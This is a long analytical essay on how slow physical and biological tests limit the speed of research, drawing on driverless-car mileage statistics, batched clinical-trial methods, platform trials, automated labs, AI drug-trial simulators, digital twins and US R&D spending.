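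But Unit 4 took more than five weeks longer than the first unit to go from fuel loading to criticality, partly because a coolant pump's motor failed and the operators had to replace the pump. Unit 4 took 256 days to go from fuel loading to commercial operation, only 34 days less than the first unit's 290.

A copy of an existing plant mainly avoids the delays caused by ignorance. Engineers have already corrected the design, operators have written procedures that work, and the regulator has fewer questions. The copy can still receive faulty parts, and it needs its own trained staff. A nuclear plant still has to raise its reactor's power in steps, and a chip factory still has to run wafers through the whole process, because those tests show whether that particular plant works.

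A company copying a plant also needs the first plant's results in time to use them. In RAND's sample, construction took two years on average, and owners needed up to another year of operation to see how well the plant worked. A company that waited for this evidence would start its second plant about three years after its first. It could avoid the wait by starting ten plants at once, but a serious design fault would then force it to rebuild part of each one.

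## Running tests in parallel, and what cannot be split

With enough money, a company can run a thousand tests at once instead of one after another. This works well when the tests do not depend on each other and an item's risk of failure does not change with age. It works badly when failures come late in an item's life, and it often does not work at all when researchers need one result before they can think of the next experiment.

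### Many units instead of many hours

If a component's risk of failing in each hour of use stays the same as it ages, engineers can learn as much about that risk by running a thousand components for one hour as by running one component for a thousand hours. Both tests provide a thousand unit-hours and the same expected number of failures. The patient-years in a heart-attack trial work the same way.

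If the risk rises with age, unit-hours are no longer interchangeable. The table compares three tests of 1,000 unit-years each. In the last column, the risk at any moment grows with the square of the component's age, so the chance of failing by a given age grows with the cube of that age.

| Test | Expected failures, constant risk | Expected failures, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units for 10 years | 10 | 10 |
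| 1,000 units for 1 year | 10 | 0.1 |
| 12,000 units for 1 month | 10 | 0.0007 |

The engineers would need 100,000 units to expect ten failures within a year under the rising risk. Even then, they would see only the components that fail unusually early, and would have to assume that the risk keeps rising in the same way. Manufacturing faults, by contrast, often show up in the first weeks, so a short test of many units can make a product look less reliable than it will be later.

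### Driverless cars

A driverless car's risk of crashing in the next mile depends on its software, the road and the other drivers, and hardly at all on how far the car has already driven. Testers can therefore add together the miles driven by different cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles it would take to show that driverless cars are safe.

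They started with the easiest case, in which the cars never kill anyone during the test. If the risk of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting *F* to that rate and the chance to 5 per cent gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. A fleet with a higher death rate than human drivers would have less than a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. Testing stronger claims about safety would take much longer.

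| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Years for 100 cars | Miles for reported injuries | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 12.5 | 3.9 million | 0.2 |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 | 125 million | 5.7 |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 500 | 161 million | 7.3 |

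Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. They calculated statistically that testing would require 8.8 billion miles, but their estimate of 400 years to drive that distance assumes only 100 cars. A post on an engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover it in 14 years.

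Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's first figure. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles three months earlier, so the fleet was adding about 4 million miles a week, compared with the 420,000 that RAND's 100 cars would have driven. At Waymo's pace, 8.8 billion miles would still take 42 years.

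The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |

Waymo made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can check the results. The results for injuries are strong evidence. The 95 per cent figure comes from about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Neither group drove in much snow, so the comparison doesn't show how the cars would do in Minnesota.

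Waymo does not yet claim a lower death rate, because it has driven too few miles to establish one. RAND's figure of 275 million miles also assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a man in another vehicle died. If that death counts as a failure, the same level of confidence requires 435 million miles.

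Software updates make the pooling less reliable. Adding up miles assumes that they all carry the same risk, but Waymo's total covers many software versions and several generations of hardware. The company says that it pools them because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that recent versions account for most of the distance. The pooled total is reasonable for estimating the service's effect on road safety so far, but it is much less informative about the newest version.

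Suppose Waymo released a new version every three months and judged each one only on the 51 million miles it drove. A version no safer than human drivers would be expected to cause 0.56 deaths in that distance, and would have a 57 per cent chance of causing none. Injuries are more common, but small changes in their rate are still hard to detect. If the old version had 34 injury crashes in a quarter and the new one were 20 per cent worse, it would have about 41, but the difference between two such counts varies by about nine through chance alone. Kalra and Paddock predicted that it would take many millions of miles to verify each change in performance. Waymo therefore approves new versions by other means, including simulation, and uses its crash record to check afterwards whether that process works.

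The human benchmark also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and RAND gives 1.12 for 2015.

### Rounds and branches

Experiments that depend on each other run in rounds. In each round, researchers design experiments, run them and read the results before choosing the next ones. In principle, they could avoid waiting by running every experiment that the results might call for. But if each round has *b* possible results, there are *b*ᵏ possible histories after *k* rounds, and each may call for a different next experiment. With ten possible results per round, covering every case after three rounds would take up to 1,000 experiments, all but one of them unnecessary. After six rounds, it would take up to a million.

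This is the worst case, because different sequences of earlier results often lead to the same experiment. Suppose engineers want to know which of 1,000 load levels is the highest a part can bear, and each test shows only whether a new part holds or breaks at one level. They can test one part at a time, halving the remaining range with each result, or test many parts at once.

| Rounds | Tests in each round | Tests in total |
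|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

If each test takes a month, testing one part at a time takes ten months and uses ten parts. Three rounds take three months and use 27 parts, which most companies would consider a good trade. Going from three rounds to one saves only two more months and uses 972 more parts.

### How few rounds are enough

Statisticians have found a similar pattern in problems where every result is uncertain. In the multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options whose average payoffs are unknown. For example, a doctor with two treatments wants to find the better one while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. The regret is the total benefit patients lose compared with giving everyone the better treatment from the start.

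A doctor running a trial would ideally learn from each patient before treating the next. But medical outcomes take time to appear, so trials have to treat patients in batches, as *Dynamic Batch Learning in High-Dimensional Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) explains. In *Batched Bandit Problems* (2015), Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues studied how much this worsens results. In their method, the doctor splits each batch before the last equally between two treatments. If one is clearly better at the end of a batch, all remaining patients get it. If neither is clearly better by the last batch, the doctor gives that batch the treatment with the higher average outcome so far.

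For *T* patients in *M* batches, worst-case regret grows roughly as *T* to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)). With no limit on the number of batches, it grows as the square root of *T*. The table applies this to 10,000 patients and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the proportions matter.

| Batches | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 464 |
| 3 | 193 |
| 4 | 136 |
| 5 | 116 |
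| One patient at a time | 100 |

The second batch removes about 95 per cent of the regret, and batches after the fourth add little. Larger trials hardly need more batches, because the number required grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of *T*. The batches should be very unequal in size. With three batches, the doctor should make the first decision after about 190 patients and the second after about 2,700. A small first batch limits the harm if one treatment is much worse, and the larger second batch can detect a smaller difference.

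Using fewer batches can save decades. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a study that measured sexually transmitted infections six months after an intervention. With their batch sizes, such a study would take 1.5 years. A standard algorithm called UCB2, which updates its choices more often, could need 56 batches, or 28 years. In some of their simulations, five batches did better than UCB2 with about 50, although UCB2 generally had lower regret.

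Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of options. After each batch, their method drops the options that are clearly doing badly. In an experiment with three options and 50,000 trials, it performed nearly as well with four batches as an algorithm with no batch limit. They also proved that no decision-maker, however intelligent, can do much better with the same number of batches, even by adjusting their sizes as results come in.

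The number of batches needed depends on how low the regret must be. When one option is much better than the others, the regret of an algorithm that learns after every trial grows only as the logarithm of *T*. Matching that in every case takes roughly log *T* batches, or about 11 for 50,000 trials. The method in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) also achieves the best possible regret with a logarithmic number of batches. Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Batched Thompson Sampling*, show that a popular method, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best, needs far fewer batches on average and works without knowing *T* in advance.

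Companies that test drugs may not care about regret. *Dynamic Batch Learning in High-Dimensional Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits* notes that their sole objective is often FDA approval rather than the welfare of the patients in the trial. The more important limitation for research in general is that all these results assume a list of options set in advance. The algorithm learns which treatment on the list is best but cannot add a new one.

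### When each result creates the next question

Checkpoint drugs, which treat cancer by releasing a brake on the immune system, show why such a list may not exist. The first one blocks a protein called CTLA-4, and getting from the gene to the drug took 24 years.

| Year | Finding | Question it raised |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | French researchers find the CTLA-4 gene in mouse T cells, a type of immune cell | What does the protein do? |
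| 1991 | The protein binds to the same molecules as CD28, which helps to activate T cells | Does it activate them too? |
| 1994–1995 | It restrains T cells, and mice without the gene die within weeks from uncontrolled T-cell growth | Would blocking it make T cells attack tumours? |
| 1996 | James Allison's group blocks it with an antibody, and mice reject their tumours | Does this work in people? |
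| 2010 | In a trial of 676 patients with advanced melanoma, those on the antibody ipilimumab live a median of about 10 months, against 6.4 on a comparison vaccine | Which other cancers and checkpoints? |
| 2011 | The FDA approves ipilimumab | |

In 1987, nobody could have listed blocking CTLA-4 as a cancer treatment, because nobody knew that the protein inhibits immune responses. Even in 1991, the available evidence suggested to many researchers that it stimulates them, in which case blocking it would have been a mistake.

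Only a small part of the 24 years was serial time. Making an antibody took months, breeding mice without the gene perhaps a year or two, and growing tumours in mice a few weeks. Researchers who had asked the right question each time could probably have got from the gene to the mouse experiment in three or four years instead of nine. They would still have needed several rounds of experiments, and then trials in people.

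The alternative would have been to test every gene. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, so blocking and boosting each of them in mice with 50 kinds of cancer would take two million experiments. That was infeasible in 1987 but is less so now. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, researchers can disable nearly every gene in a large population of cells, one gene per cell, and see within weeks which cells grow or die. Such a screen can replace several rounds of guessing with one large experiment. It works only for effects that researchers can measure in the cells or animals they have, and it doesn't explain why a gene matters.

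Amodei allows for this kind of dependence in his forecast. *From Machines of Loving Grace*, an annotated page of quotations from his essay, includes his remark that he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". He reasons that researchers have to repeat the cycle some minimum number of times, however many experiments they run in parallel. Nobody knows the minimum for a discovery that hasn't happened yet, but work on CTLA-4 took at least four cycles to reach the first patient.

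### Platform trials

When doctors have a list of treatments, they can test several at once in a platform trial, which is a single trial with a shared control group. New treatments can join the trial and failed ones can leave. If each group needs 2,000 patients, four separate trials need 16,000, while a platform with four treatments and one control group needs 10,000. The hospitals also sign one contract and train their staff once.

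The best-known example is the RECOVERY trial, which the University of Oxford ran in British hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. The first patient joined on 19 March 2020, nine days after the investigators drafted the protocol. By mid-June the trial had enrolled more than 11,500 patients at about 175 hospitals. Staff had to collect very little data, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days.

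| Treatment | Result announced | Deaths within 28 days, treated | Deaths within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 5 June 2020 | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Dexamethasone | 16 June 2020 | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir | 29 June 2020 | 23% | 22% |
| Tocilizumab | 11 February 2021 | 31% | 35% |

(The percentages are from the final publications. Tocilizumab was for sicker patients, so its death rates are higher in both groups.)

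Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, was the first drug shown to reduce deaths from Covid-19. The result came 89 days after the first patient joined the trial, and at least 28 of those days were serial time. The investigators saved time almost everywhere else, on contracts, recruitment and data collection. They could do this partly because hospitals were full of suitable patients and all the drugs already had known doses and side effects. The hydroxychloroquine result was also valuable, because doctors around the world were giving the drug to patients without good evidence.

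A platform trial can't shorten the wait for results when a disease progresses slowly. STAMPEDE, a British platform trial in prostate cancer, began enrolling men in 2005. It added the drug abiraterone in November 2011 without setting up a new trial, but the investigators didn't report that the drug extended survival until June 2017.

### Automated laboratories

Robots can speed up research by running more experiments in each round and by shortening the gap between rounds. A robot that runs around the clock at a chemist's pace works 168 hours a week, compared with the chemist's 40, which makes it about four times as productive.

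In July 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported a larger gain. Their automated laboratory makes quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals, by pumping chemicals through a thin channel. Earlier systems of this kind pumped in one mixture, waited up to an hour for the reaction to finish, and then measured the result. The new one changes the mixture continuously and takes a reading every half second, which yielded at least ten times as much data in the same time. The chemicals react no faster, but with more data the software needs fewer attempts to find a good recipe.

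Other groups report how much work they did but not how much time they saved. At MIT, a system called CRESt tried more than 900 combinations of elements for a fuel-cell catalyst in three months in 2025, and ran 3,500 tests on them. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein without living cells, which Ginkgo's robots tested over six rounds. The best mixture cut the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent compared with the previous record. A human team could hardly have prepared that many mixtures by hand, but neither project included a comparison team working without automation, so the speed-up in calendar time is unknown.

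Automation helps most when the reaction or test itself finishes within hours or days, as in all these projects. Suppose a chemist spends two days preparing an experiment, one day running the reaction and four days analysing the results. If a robot and an AI system cut the preparation and analysis to an hour each, a round takes just over a day instead of seven, so the laboratory can run six or seven times as many rounds. If the experiment is a battery test that runs for 90 days, the same equipment shortens the round from 96 days to just over 90. Even if the laboratory tests a thousand batteries side by side, it can complete only four rounds a year.

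## Simulation in place of physical tests

A computer can simulate a 90-day battery test in minutes, but a company saves the 90 days only if it trusts the result enough to skip the real test. Most simulation instead helps companies choose which drugs or designs to test, or run tests with fewer patients or prototypes. Better choices avoid some failures, but each remaining test takes as long as before. Smaller tests save time on recruitment or construction but don't shorten the follow-up.

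### Virtual drug trials

In July 2026, BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, sent Reuters its forecasts for several drug trials before the results were known. The company uses DNA data to simulate people who meet a trial's entry criteria, then simulates how they respond to the drug. By October, it had been right about five of six trials, according to *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

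| Drug | Condition | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziltivekimab (Novo Nordisk) | Heart disease | First trial fails | Failed |
| Del-desiran (Novartis) | A muscular dystrophy | No significant benefit | Failed |
| Wainua (AstraZeneca and Ionis) | Heart disease | Weak benefit | Weak benefit |
| Melanoma vaccine (Moderna and Merck) | Skin cancer | Success | Success |
| Pneumococcal vaccine (Vaxcyte) | Pneumonia and related infections | Success | Success |
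| Pelacarsen (Novartis) | Heart disease | Success | Failed |

The forecast for del-desiran was the most impressive because investors expected the drug to succeed. Novartis had acquired it in a $12 billion takeover, its chief executive predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year, and the failure cut the company's market value by $30 billion. Graham and Satija report in *Novartis shares sink on second pipeline setback this week* that the trial measured how quickly patients could open a clenched fist, and that the drug did not improve this significantly. The trial had nearly 160 patients, and Novartis claimed "evidence of clinical activity" on other measures without giving figures, according to BioSpace's *Novartis’ $12B Avidity acquisition hits Phase 3 speedbump as dystrophy drug disappoints* (2026). So BioinvestGPT was right about the trial, but the drug may still have some effect.

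Six forecasts are too few to prove much. If Wainua's weak benefit counts as a failure, four of the six drugs failed, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been right four times. A forecaster who is right two-thirds of the time has a 35 per cent chance of getting at least five out of six, and someone guessing by coin flip has an 11 per cent chance. It would take about 70 forecasts to have a 90 per cent chance of distinguishing a forecaster who is right five-sixths of the time from one who is right two-thirds of the time.

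BioinvestGPT had also predicted that Biogen's drug litifilimab would fail in two phase 3 trials in systemic lupus, the most common type of lupus. Biogen (2026) announced in December that both had missed their main goal. Both trials tested the same drug in the same disease, so the two predictions count for little more than one. Failure was also an easy guess, since analysts quoted in BioSpace's *Biogen’s lupus bet offers mixed results* describe systemic lupus as historically "a very tough indication". Diana Gallagher, who heads clinical development in this area at Biogen, had pointed out in October that regulators had approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so an algorithm trained on past results could be prone to predicting failure. About 12 per cent of drug candidates win approval, so an algorithm that rejected every one would be right about 88 per cent of the time. A fair test would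 therefore compare a simulator's predictions with forecasts based on the usual success rate for the same disease and phase.

Even a mediocre simulator could be useful. Suppose 30 out of every 100 drugs entering phase 3 work, and a simulator correctly classifies 80 per cent of the drugs that work and 80 per cent of those that don't. It would select 24 drugs that work and 14 that don't, which raises the success rate from 30 to 63 per cent. A company that tests the selected drugs one at a time in four-year trials would wait about six years on average for its first success, instead of 13.

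The same simulator would reject six drugs that work, and if the company never tests them, it will never learn that they do. Francisco Beca, the chief medical officer of QuantHealth, another simulation company, suggests that by 2027 to 2029 it may no longer be ethical to put patients through a trial that will most likely fail. His concern is reasonable, but companies would have to keep testing some rejected drugs to find out how often the simulator is wrong.

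Companies can also use simulation to decide which diseases to try a drug in. Foster's *Can virtual patients predict whether a drug will succeed?* describes one company, Phase Advance, that is doing this for a treatment aimed at tissue short of oxygen. Other systems look for patterns in past trials. The business news site Inc. Russia reports that Virtual Biotech, a group of AI agents that work together, analysed 55,984 trials and found that drugs acting on genes typical of particular cell types were 48 per cent more likely to reach the market. If 10 per cent of drugs normally reach the market, about 15 per cent of these would. This finding could help a company choose among targets, but it can't establish whether any one drug will succeed.

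### Digital twins and smaller trials

A prognostic digital twin is a prediction of how one patient would fare without the new treatment. Developers train a model on records of earlier patients who received a placebo or the usual care. When someone joins a trial, the model uses their age, test results and other starting data to predict their outcome. The investigators still randomise and follow patients, but in the analysis they adjust each patient's outcome for the prediction. This removes some of the variation in outcomes that has nothing to do with the treatment.

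If the outcome is a score, such as the change on a memory test, the variance of the estimated treatment effect is approximately

variance = σ²(1 − ρ²)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of treated and control patients, and ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes. Without a model, ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter, so the trial can reach the same precision with a quarter fewer patients.

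The table shows the formula's results for a trial that would otherwise need 300 patients in each group. Companies often prefer to shrink only the control group, because volunteers usually hope to get the drug.

| Correlation | Patients if both groups shrink | Patients if only the control group shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 treated, 300 control | 300 treated, 300 control |
| 0.3 | 273 treated, 273 control | 300 treated, 251 control |
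| 0.5 | 225 treated, 225 control | 300 treated, 180 control |
| 0.7 | 153 treated, 153 control | 300 treated, 103 control |

The American company Unlearn makes such twins for Alzheimer's trials and has worked with Roche. Swissinfo's *AI's next pharma challenge* reports that they could reduce control groups by around 35 per cent. By the formula, this requires a correlation of only about 0.46. A 600-patient trial would shrink to 495, and at 25 patients a month, enrolment would take 20 months instead of 24. With 18 months of follow-up per patient, the trial would take 38 months instead of 42. Even a perfect twin could not shorten the follow-up, because it predicts how a patient would do without the drug, and investigators still have to observe the patients who take it.

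Twins are much less useful for counting rare events. Suppose a tenth of the patients have a 10 per cent risk of a heart attack during the trial and the rest have a 1 per cent risk. A model that predicted every patient's risk exactly would still reduce the variance by only about 4 per cent, because it is a matter of chance which of the high-risk patients have a heart attack.

A poor model makes the trial less efficient than the investigators hoped, but it doesn't make a useless drug look effective, because randomisation ensures the model's errors affect both groups alike. The European Medicines Agency accepted Unlearn's method in 2022 for phase 2 and 3 trials with this kind of continuous outcome. Dropping the control group and comparing treated patients only with their twins would be riskier. If a model trained on old records predicts a loss of six points on the memory test, but better care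 now limits the loss to five, a useless drug will appear to prevent one point of loss.

### Where a model has replaced a test

Regulators are most willing to drop a test when other evidence can answer the same question. Biosimilars are near copies of biological drugs that have already been through trials, so the main question is whether the copy matches the original. Chemists can often answer this more precisely by analysing the two molecules than doctors can by comparing patients. In October 2025, the FDA proposed to stop asking for comparative efficacy trials of most biosimilars. It said these trials typically take one to three years. Companies could save that time because others had already waited for the results of the original drug's trials.

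Companies normally run a two-year cancer study in rats for any drug that people will take for a long time. Since 2022, an addendum to the ICH guideline S1B has allowed a company to argue that the study would add nothing useful. The company has to consider what the drug's target does, what else the drug acts on, and whether it damages DNA, disturbs hormones or affects the immune system. It also examines tissue from shorter rat studies for early signs of cancer.

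Before changing the rule, regulators asked companies to predict the results of unfinished rat studies, then compared the predictions with the results. Regulators therefore had to wait for a set of two-year studies to finish before they could excuse later companies from running such studies. They still expect stronger evidence when a drug's target is new. The waiver spares many animals but usually saves little calendar time, because the rat study runs alongside the clinical trials. The rat study would fit even within the 49 months of the fast heart-disease programme described earlier.

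The FDA is also moving away from other animal tests. Congress removed the legal requirement for them in 2022, and in April 2025 the agency announced a plan to replace many of them with computer models of toxicity and laboratory-grown human tissue, starting with tests of antibody drugs. Animal tests don't always predict harm in people. In 2006, six men in London became critically ill within hours of receiving TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at 500 times the dose. A replacement therefore only has to predict harm in people as well as the animal test did. It could save some months before the first human trial, but it wouldn't shorten the trials.

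Car makers simulate many crashes before they crash a real car. This saves them the time it takes to build prototypes, since the crash itself lasts only about a tenth of a second. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, accepts simulations of some side impacts if the manufacturer shows that they match physical tests.

American rules for large aircraft allow a manufacturer to prove a structure's strength by calculation only if it resembles structures for which the method has already proved reliable. Otherwise the manufacturer has to test it. The rules also require a full-scale test for metal fatigue, which can take years, but airlines can start flying the aircraft before the test ends. Until then, no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has survived. Boeing began fatigue testing the 787 in 2010, delivered the first aircraft to an airline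 in 2011, and finished the test in 2015 after 165,000 simulated flights. The test averaged about 90 flights a day, far more than any airliner makes, so the test airframe stayed well ahead of the aircraft in service.

### How to judge a model

Engineers and regulators assess whether a model is credible for a particular use. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers set out this approach for medical devices in its 2018 standard V&V 40, and in 2025 the FDA proposed a similar one for AI models used in drug applications. Developers state the question and the model's part in answering it, then consider how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater the reliance and the potential harm, the more evidence they need that the model is credible.

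Some of this evidence concerns the software, since a programming error can produce wrong predictions even when the theory is correct. The rest comes from comparing predictions with measurements the developers did not use to build the model, and from checking how much the predictions change when uncertain inputs change.

The drug pelacarsen shows why it matters what a model is used for. It lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. A model of how far each dose lowers lipoprotein(a) is easy to check, because blood tests measure the effect within months. Before 2026, nobody could check a model of how many heart attacks the drug would prevent, because no large trial had lowered lipoprotein(a) this far and counted heart attacks. A company could reasonably have used the first model to choose the dose without trusting the second to replace the trial.

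The law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi recommend something similar in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. They want the FDA to identify the uncertainty each requirement addresses and accept a validated model wherever it can resolve that uncertainty. They also want developers to test models against patients' outcomes instead of against other models. This seems sensible, since two models trained on the same records may make the same mistake.

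### Does a simulator need long-term data first?

The main objection to replacing long tests with simulation has four premises.

1. People should not rely on a simulator's predictions of long-term effects until someone has compared such predictions with real outcomes.
2. Long-term outcomes take a long time to appear.
3. For a new mechanism, nobody has observed any long-term outcomes yet.
4. A simulator that works for old mechanisms may not work for a new one.

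If all of these are true, the first drug or material that works in a new way needs a long test, however good the simulator is.

The better scientists understand a process, the less they need to check their predictions about it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2100 because they have tested the laws of motion on many earlier eclipses. But predictions based on known physics can still be wrong when many processes interact. The standard solar-panel tests missed the cracking of the polyamide backsheets because they left out a combination of stresses, and a simulation that left out the same combination would have missed it too.

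Data on long-term outcomes may also exist already. Since 1992, the United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without test explosions, partly by using simulations that scientists check against more than a thousand earlier tests. Hospital records and old drug trials contain decades of patient data. Crop models and early predictions of battery life also draw on old records. Predictions based on such records are most reliable for cases similar to those recorded.

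A new drug may work in the same way as a gene variant that some people are born with. Children inherit variants from their parents largely by chance, so comparing people with and without the variant is a bit like a randomised trial that began at conception. Geneticists call this Mendelian randomisation. In 2006, Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues reported that Black Americans with variants that disable a gene called PCSK9 had 28 per cent less LDL cholesterol than those without them, and an 88 per cent lower risk of coronary heart disease over 15 years. Companies then developed drugs that block the protein made by this gene. In a large trial published in 2017, one of these drugs, evolocumab, reduced LDL cholesterol by 59 per cent and major cardiovascular events by 15 per cent over about two years.

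The genetic evidence correctly indicated the direction of the effect but overestimated its size. The drug lowered cholesterol twice as much as the variants did, yet prevented a much smaller share of the disease. This is probably because carriers have low cholesterol all their lives, while the patients in the trial started treatment after their arteries were damaged.

Two heart drugs that failed in 2026 are stronger evidence for the objection. 虎嗅网's *IL-6抑制剂ziltivekimab三项III期临床失败，心血管抗炎赛道遭遇重估* (2026) explains that Mendelian randomisation had linked stronger signalling by the inflammatory protein IL-6 with coronary heart disease. One of the drugs, ziltivekimab, blocks IL-6, and in phase 2 it reduced a blood marker of inflammation by 77 to 92 per cent, compared with 4 per cent on placebo. But in a phase 3 trial that followed 6,376 people for a median of 3.7 years, the hazard ratio was 0.99 (95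 per cent confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11).

According to BioSpace's *Novo’s troubled cardio drug could find niche in less sick patients*, the investigators suggested that they had chosen the wrong patients, many of whom had advanced heart and kidney disease. The investigators may be right, since canakinumab, which blocks an earlier step in the same inflammatory process, reduced cardiovascular events by 15 per cent in a 2017 trial. But if they are right, the genetic evidence did not show which patients the drug could help.

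The genetic case for pelacarsen looked even better. *Cardiologists Expected This New Drug To Prevent Heart Attacks* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that genes determine roughly 90 per cent of a person's lipoprotein(a) level and that heart doctors widely expected the drug to work. According to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), the drug lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78 per cent in a trial of more than 8,300 adults but did not significantly delay heart attacks, strokes and other major events.

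EURweb's *Drug Cut Genetic Cholesterol 78%, But Heart Risks Didn't Fall* reports that the average participant was 60 and that the cardiologist Karol Watson suggested treatment may have started too late. A small benefit is still possible. In an additional analysis described in BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026), 380 patients on pelacarsen had a major event, compared with 434 on placebo. The difference is 54, and chance alone makes the difference between two such counts vary by about 29. However, 35 per cent of the patients on pelacarsen stopped treatment early, and those who took it without interruption did no better than the placebo group.

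BioinvestGPT's mistake about pelacarsen illustrates the objection. Its co-founder Bragi Lovetrue said "we got the mechanism wrong", because the simulation had left out inherited differences in the size of the particle. The company learned this by analysing its forecast after the trial failed. It can correct the model for the next drug of this kind, but only because thousands of people took part in a seven-year trial.

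Researchers could use past trials to test whether success with old mechanisms carries over to new ones, which would avoid another long wait. They could train a simulator only on data available in 2005, for example, and have it predict the results for every type of drug that first reached phase 3 after that. If it did well on twenty unfamiliar types, its predictions for the next one would deserve some trust. Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult, though, because the recent text used to train a language model probably includes the results of those trials.

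The objection therefore seems right about most first-of-a-kind drugs today, but it is weaker for later drugs that work in the same way, because the first drug's trial provides the long-term data. The objection also does not rule out that simulators will one day prove reliable across many new mechanisms, though six or seven forecasts are far too few to show this.

### Virtual cells

Some researchers hope to predict the effects of new mechanisms by simulating biology from the cell upwards. A virtual-cell model is usually a neural network trained on measurements of gene activity in cells with and without a disturbance such as a drug or a disabled gene. It predicts how gene activity would change in an experiment nobody has run.

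Results so far are mixed. In 2025, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, reported that its model State outperformed simpler methods at predicting how a known treatment would affect a different type of cell. The same year, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared seven earlier deep-learning models with deliberately simple calculations. When researchers activated two genes at once, none of the models predicted the result better than adding the two genes' separate effects did. For genes not disturbed in the training data, the models did not consistently outperform a simple linear formula.

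On this evidence, virtual-cell models in 2026 could help researchers choose experiments when the treatment or cell type was familiar. They could not reliably predict the effect of disturbing an unfamiliar gene, and none appears to have predicted a drug's long-term effect on patients well enough to replace a trial.

A perfect virtual cell would speed up drug discovery. If a project needs 20 rounds of cell experiments at two weeks each, simulating all of them would save up to 40 weeks. But the data used to build virtual cells mostly show how cells respond within hours or days. For Tahoe-100M, one of the largest public datasets, researchers measured cancer cells 24 hours after adding a drug. Whether a patient has a heart attack five years into treatment also depends on their arteries, blood and immune system, and on how these change over that time.

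## How much research and output depends on slow physical steps

Some companies can't sell a new product until a slow test has finished, while others can release one the day they finish writing it. How much slow tests matter to the whole economy depends on how much research spending goes on them, how much output comes from industries whose new products need them, and how much productivity growth comes through those products. There is no official US figure for any of these shares. The main government survey of business research sorts spending by industry, funder and type of research, but not by how long the work has to wait. An estimate therefore has to combine official totals with assumptions about each industry.

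### Research spending

American companies carried out $722 billion of research and development in 2023, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (*Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*). The total rose to $765 billion in 2024 (SSTI's *Useful Stats*), but the breakdown by industry used here is for 2023.

Drug makers spent $114 billion of their own money on R&D that year, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*, and another $12 billion from outside funders. About $79 billion of this $126 billion went to development, the category that should include most trials in people.

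In the table, a test is slow if a physical or biological process makes it last weeks or longer. The spending figures are official, but the percentages are judgements.

| Industry | Research spending | Slow tests, low estimate | Slow tests, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | $126 billion | 30% | 63% |
| Other chemicals | $11 billion | 10% | 40% |
| All other manufacturing | $257 billion | 5% | 25% |
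| Everything else, including software | $328 billion | 1% | 10% |
| **Total** | **$722 billion** | **8% ($55 billion)** | **25% ($180 billion)** |

For medicines, the high estimate counts all development spending as spending on slow tests. The low estimate counts about half, because development also includes manufacturing work, and much of a trial's budget pays for contracts and data cleaning.

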